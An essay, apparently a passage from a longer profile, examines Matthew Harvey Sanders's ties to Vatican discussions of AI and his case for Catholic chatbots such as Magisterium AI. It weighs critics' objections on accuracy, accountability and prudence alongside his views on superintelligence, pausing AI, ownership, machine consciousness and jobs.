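Most of the evidence that Sanders advises Church leaders comes from his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Labenz, had heard that Sanders was "at least an occasional visitor to the Vatican" who took part in conversations that help inform the pope's advisers. Sanders replied that he had "occasionally been asked" to explain the new technologies and their likely effects. He said that Church leaders are mostly philosophers and theologians who usually hear from academics studying AI's effects, while he offers the view of someone who builds it. He said he tells them what he is seeing and reminds them that AI is a tool, though maybe not a neutral one.

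He did not say who asks him, how often, or whether he has ever put advice in writing. The claim is modest and easy to believe, given how long he has worked with people in the Vatican. He also thinks that fear of AI sometimes biases these discussions, especially among people whose fields AI is likely to disrupt. He may be right, but he has his own bias because he sells AI. He told Thomas that he had given a talk on AI to a Catholic bishops' conference, which is an assembly of the bishops of a country or region and is not part of the Holy See.

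The Holy See brings its official consultants specific questions, and they write documents in reply. One of them is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian. In Roland Berger's *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, he described his role as "an official element of advice in a broader framework". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also has a formal position, as a member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Sanders mentioned that appointment with delight because he wants the pope to hear from more people who build AI. When Sanders spoke of the pope's advisers, he did not include himself.

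In May 2026 Leo approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which shares information among Vatican departments and drafts policy on the use of AI. Its members represent four dicasteries and three pontifical academies, so the head of an outside company would not ordinarily have a seat. Sanders suggested in a press interview that the commission help create a Catholic benchmark.

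His part in the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* is better documented. Leo presented the encyclical in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May 2026, before an audience that included heads of dicasteries, diplomats and journalists. The Archdiocese of Toronto lists Sanders "among the technology leaders invited". The Catholic Register, which reprinted some of his comments as *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), calls him "a guest". The speakers included Czerny and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Sanders does not claim to have spoken at the presentation, but says he listened to the speeches and talked with several members of the Anthropic team afterwards.

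Sanders does not claim to have helped write the encyclical. Six months earlier, he told Labenz that he expected the pope's coming document to contain a high-level reminder of what life and civilisation are for. He spoke of it as a prediction, as an outsider would, but anyone who had worked on a draft would presumably have had to be discreet.

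## What Sanders argues about AI, and the objections

Sanders argues publicly that the Church should build and control its own AI. He reasons that Catholics already take questions of faith to chatbots, that whoever owns a system determines its answers, and that developers can make those answers faithful to Church teaching.

*In Defense of Catholic AI* (2025), his letter to the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, makes the case most directly. It responds to Lily Abadal, who had warned in the online journal *Public Discourse* against using tools like his in catechesis, the teaching of the faith.

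### The alternative to a Catholic chatbot

Priests and trained catechists are in short supply, and Sanders argues in the letter that for most people online, the alternative to Magisterium AI is a "secular, relativist, and often anti-Catholic LLM" rather than a conversation with a priest. He repeated the point to Shiner in November 2026, saying that a ban would only push people towards private AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see.

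Some people may also prefer a machine to a person. Catholic World Report's *We need some real perspective on AI and evangelization* compares them to a homeowner who is curious about a missionary's faith but would rather take the pamphlet than have an awkward talk on the doorstep. Sanders told his London audience about a Brazilian software developer who began using Magisterium AI to challenge Catholicism, came to think the Church might be right, and was preparing to join it. Longbeard had just hired the developer. He is the kind of user Sanders has in mind, but he is a single example, chosen by Sanders, whose company sells the product.

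The argument is weaker for people who already want a Catholic answer. Without Magisterium AI, they might well open the Catechism or a Catholic website. Sanders also makes general chatbots sound worse than they probably are. In True Catholic AI's test, most stated Church teaching fairly accurately, though they hedged it.

His argument about ownership is stronger. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told Shiner, and a company does choose its model's training data, instructions and refusals. But this also applies to Longbeard, which the Church doesn't own. The company decides what goes into the library and how the model should use it, and it has always depended on models built by others. A bishop who takes the warning seriously has a reason to hesitate over Magisterium AI too. Longbeard is no doubt much closer to the bishop's views than Google is, but Sanders's argument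 better supports the Church running its own system than buying one from a sympathetic company.

### Whether a system can be faithful

Abadal's first objection is that language models produce what is statistically likely rather than what is true, so developers can reduce invented answers but never eliminate them. She asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers, and it replied that it could.

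Sanders answered that people make mistakes too, and asked whether any priest had ever explained the Trinity badly. He claimed that his service's fidelity to Church teaching "far exceeds the average layperson" and many clergy. The claim is plausible for questions with a settled answer, but he cited no test.

The comparison leaves out scale. A priest's bad explanation reaches one parish, while a flaw in a chatbot can reach everyone who asks the same question, in dozens of languages. Even if 99 per cent of its answers were reliable, a million questions would produce 10,000 bad ones. Sanders also fears a single crazy reply spreading online.

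Phyllis Zagano (2025), a scholar who has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, found a more believable error, which is harder to spot than a crazy reply. In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, she describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained to that office, citing two articles from a conservative academic journal. The Church does exclude women from the priesthood, but Zagano was right that the Holy See had not closed the question of deacons. She also reports that the service gave the plain teaching on homosexuality and COVID-19 vaccines.

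In 2024 the service had made a similar mistake about blessings for people in same-sex relationships. Both times its answer described a stricter prohibition than the Church had issued. Two errors don't establish a bias, but a system designed above all for fidelity could easily err toward strictness, because strict answers look faithful.

In London, Sanders also called the Church's texts "radically consistent" and argued that this makes them unusually good training data, so a small model can learn from them what a larger one needs the whole internet to learn. Catholics hold that doctrine is consistent, but the documents differ in date and authority, and some replace others. Pope Francis changed the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty in 2018, so a library with both versions contains two answers. To be faithful, a system has to identify which text is in force and when the Church has not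 decided a question.

Sanders's most useful proposal is for the Vatican's AI commission to help create a Catholic benchmark, a standard test of how faithful different models are to Church teaching. The commission would draw on Catholic scholars and universities around the world, so theologians outside Longbeard would decide what counts as a faithful answer. They could include questions, like Zagano's, where the faithful answer is that the matter is open. Buyers could use the test to compare Longbeard with its rivals.

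Even a good benchmark would probably miss very rare failures, because finding them takes an enormous number of questions. Longbeard would also profit from a high score on a Vatican-branded test, so the company should not help write the questions. Sanders made the proposal in Crux, a news site that Longbeard has sponsored.

### Marc Barnes and the case for deletion

Marc Barnes, who edits the Catholic magazine New Polity, would object to Magisterium AI even if it never made a mistake. He wrote the magazine's *Delete Magisterium AI* over Christmas 2025 in reply to the London lecture. He thinks chatbots are evil because their design draws people into "conversing with a thing that cannot converse". He does not think language models are evil, and he admires Longbeard's work digitising old books.

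Sanders argues that knowing an AI is only a machine is no excuse. He imagines an Israelite who danced around the golden calf and then told Moses he had known all along it was a statue. The man still took part in the worship, whatever he believed.

Barnes also objects that a chatbot can state the faith only with a "probably". A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and Barnes says a dice roll is still a dice roll even if it always comes up six. This is the weakest part of his case, because developers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely word, and Barnes would presumably still object.

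Barnes seems more troubled that no one answers for what the service generates, and he calls it "irresponsible" in that literal sense. He sees catechesis as a form of witness. The apostles reported what they had seen and heard, and the Church has handed on their testimony ever since. A printed catechism has no speaker present either, but people wrote it and bishops approved it, whereas Magisterium AI composes new paragraphs about God that no believer has said.

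Sanders replied on Longbeard's website. According to Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *Can Catholics Talk to AI Chatbots?* (2026), he defended the service as a tool that sends people back to the sources and does not replace teachers, pastors or the Church's living authority. Barnes wrote a second essay in response, and his debate with Sanders came out on 29 January 2026 as a podcast episode, The Faith & AI Project's *Can Catholics Talk to Chatbots?* (2026). According to the summary in New Polity's *Debate*, Sanders argued that Catholics should embrace the technology and that the Vatican is open to the creation of "a true artificial intelligence". That wording comes from his opponent's magazine, so Sanders may have put it more cautiously.

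Sanders's defence works for part of what the service does. A search tool that displayed a passage from an encyclical would not pretend to be anyone, and Barnes could hardly object to it. But Magisterium AI also holds conversations, and when Barnes asked what God wanted from his life, its reply expressed hope that he would find peace and suggested a prayer. Longbeard could remove the good wishes by changing the model's instructions, but giving up the personal advice would be much harder, since users began asking about their own lives within weeks of the launch. Barnes most wants to stop the use Sanders values most, which is helping a struggling person apply Church teaching.

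Sanders and Barnes both believe that technology carries a worldview. Sanders thinks it comes from the training data and the owner's choices, so he believes a Catholic company can correct it. Barnes thinks the chat itself carries the worldview, and that better data would not change this.

Sanders and Barnes also read Pope Leo differently. Sanders told his London audience that Leo's message to the 2025 Builders AI Forum had urged them not to view their work with suspicion, and he took from it a "marching order" to build tools like Magisterium AI. Barnes points out that Leo never said this. Leo had asked for moral discernment, which seems to require some suspicion. In a later message, quoted in New Polity's *Pope Leo XIV on AI Chatbots*, Leo called for overcoming the "anthropomorphizing tendencies of AI systems", meaning their imitation of people. By November 2026 Sanders was listing false affection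 from AI models among the main problems for the Church, along with forgery and dependence on systems with a different worldview. Barnes was right to worry about chatbots' friendly manner, though neither statement condemns them altogether.

Barnes is less persuasive on history. He notes that Catholics in the West built their own newspapers, radio stations and television channels while churchgoing declined, and that the Church grew fastest in places where these media arrived late. But he concedes that Catholic media may have slowed the decline, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

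He also mentions that his free trial ran out after ten questions, and that Sanders, who says there is no choice but to build Catholic AI, is selling it. Sanders could still be right, but his word alone is not enough to establish that the Church needs such a product.

Abadal makes a more practical objection, which Sanders has not really answered. She argues that prudence, the virtue of applying general principles to particular cases, comes only with practice, like learning to shoot a basketball. People who let a chatbot work out their moral problems get less practice. Sanders replied that his service is an "off-ramp" that gives an answer and sends people back to their parish and the sacraments. That addresses the danger of chatting for hours, but users can still accept a quick answer without thinking the problem through. Sanders also doesn't say in his letter or his lecture how many users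 reach a parish.

### Superintelligence and human flourishing

Sanders expects AI to go far beyond chatbots. He said in London that the leading laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which could solve new kinds of problems. If such a system could also write good code, it could improve itself repeatedly, and the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might then take months or even days. Sanders treats this future as more or less settled. He says the Church is already in the middle of the change, and the remaining question is who will write the code that governs what comes after it.

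He wants these systems to serve human flourishing. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the most important thing the pope could do is remind people what flourishing consists of. He admitted that its conditions are surprisingly hard to list, but said most people have a pretty good sense of them. His examples were low crime, enough food, parents with time for their children, and strong marriages.

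Nobody favours hunger, but people who want strong marriages disagree about who can marry and when a marriage should end. Sanders noted in the same interview that the Catholic Church does not recognise a marriage between two men. In London he went further and said that true flourishing comes from sacrifice, service and communion with others. He imagined Ephrem correcting a secular model's answer that suffering is meaningless by explaining that suffering can be redemptive, but many people would agree with the secular answer.

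People who accept the whole list still have to rank its items. Sanders likes the idea of a colony on Mars but would put food and schools first, and an AI system with real power would constantly have to make such choices. His foundation, Humanity 2.0, was still working on its ranking of obstacles after five years. His remark to EWTN News that nobody can align AI with a billion people is also hard to reconcile with the idea that most people already know what flourishing is. He could reasonably say that everyone shares a basic minimum and that each community should add the rest, but such a minimum would leave out much of what he described in London.

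### Slowing down

Sanders sympathises with people who want to pause AI development. He told the London audience that the average AI engineer sees a roughly 40 per cent chance of the technology destroying civilisation, and asked his listeners whether they would drive over a bridge if an engineer gave it those odds of collapsing. He named no survey, and the figure is well above the typical answer in large surveys of AI researchers.

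He nonetheless thinks a pause is hopeless, because the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by racing no matter what the other does, even if both would be safer stopping. He added that China might well win, since its models had nearly caught up, it was building power stations quickly, and its companies could collect data that Western privacy laws protect.

Governments have sometimes escaped this kind of trap through agreements they could verify, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear arms. Sanders did not consider this in the lecture. Barnes rejects the talk of inevitability because most young people in his town live without smartphones and don't miss them. Their example shows that a community can turn down a product, but unlike a national government, the town doesn't face a rival state.

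Sanders also does not want the Church to campaign for detailed rules. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Church leaders are still struggling to understand the technology. *Magnifica Humanitas* seems to have been roughly the high-level reminder he had predicted, since Crux describes it as being about what it means to be human and how AI will affect the world. Sanders told Crux that the technology is growing faster than people can imagine. In November 2026 he told Clarke that moving ahead was "absolutely worth the risk". He may not have had the 40 per cent in mind, but the remark is hard to reconcile with his bridge.

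### Who should own AI

Even if nobody can stop the AI race, Sanders wants to prevent a few companies from owning the result. He appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should handle a matter. He warned in London that families that depend on a few giant models would become "digital serfs" who hand over their data and get back someone else's morality. He wants families to own AI that runs at home. Labenz, introducing the podcast, says the same principle supports open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify.

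Ephrem would only partly deliver this. It would pass hard questions to the big commercial models, so the family would own the filter but depend on other companies for most of the intelligence. Open release also carries a risk that Sanders should take seriously, given his own fears, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. That risk is small for a model the size of Ephrem, but it might not be for the most powerful models.

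### Machine consciousness

Sanders does not believe current AI is sentient. He named subjective experience, awareness, emotions and memory as the signs he would look for, and told Labenz he wasn't convinced any system had any of them. At first he would not concede that a sentient machine is possible, then said it might be, since he does not know the whole of God's plan. He believes consciousness comes from God, so he thinks a conscious machine would matter a great deal to theology, though he doubts it would shake the Holy See's faith.

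Sanders would treat a machine as sentient if it showed all the signs and nobody could rule sentience out, more for people's sake than for the machine's. He said that cruelty to something that looks human is bad for the soul, and that even a good carpenter looks after his tools. He would also evangelise AI systems if the pope told Catholics to do so.

Abadal is much less open, arguing that even a sentient AI would not be made in God's image and could not receive the gifts of the Holy Spirit, so it could never have spiritual authority. Sanders could accept most of that, because he claims no such authority for his product. In London he pictured a believer telling a superintelligence, "You are a tool. I am a person."

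### Work

Sanders told Labenz that about 80 per cent of jobs in the present economy will probably disappear. He gave no date or calculation. He reasons that AI and robots need no benefits and can work almost around the clock, so competition will force employers to use them. In London he said that office workers such as paralegals and accountants would lose their jobs first and manual workers later, as robots improved, and he feared "pitchforks in the streets".

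Sanders considers some form of guaranteed income necessary but not sufficient. He said in London that money combined with endless digital entertainment would be "a recipe for despair" because it treats a person as a mouth to feed and a mind to amuse. He hopes people will use their free time for marriage, children, their neighbours and the land, and will make things because they feel born to make them. He jokingly calls this the "Etsy economy", after the online marketplace for handmade goods, and expects buyers to pay extra for human work. Those buyers would mostly be living on the guaranteed income, and he did not explain who would pay for it.
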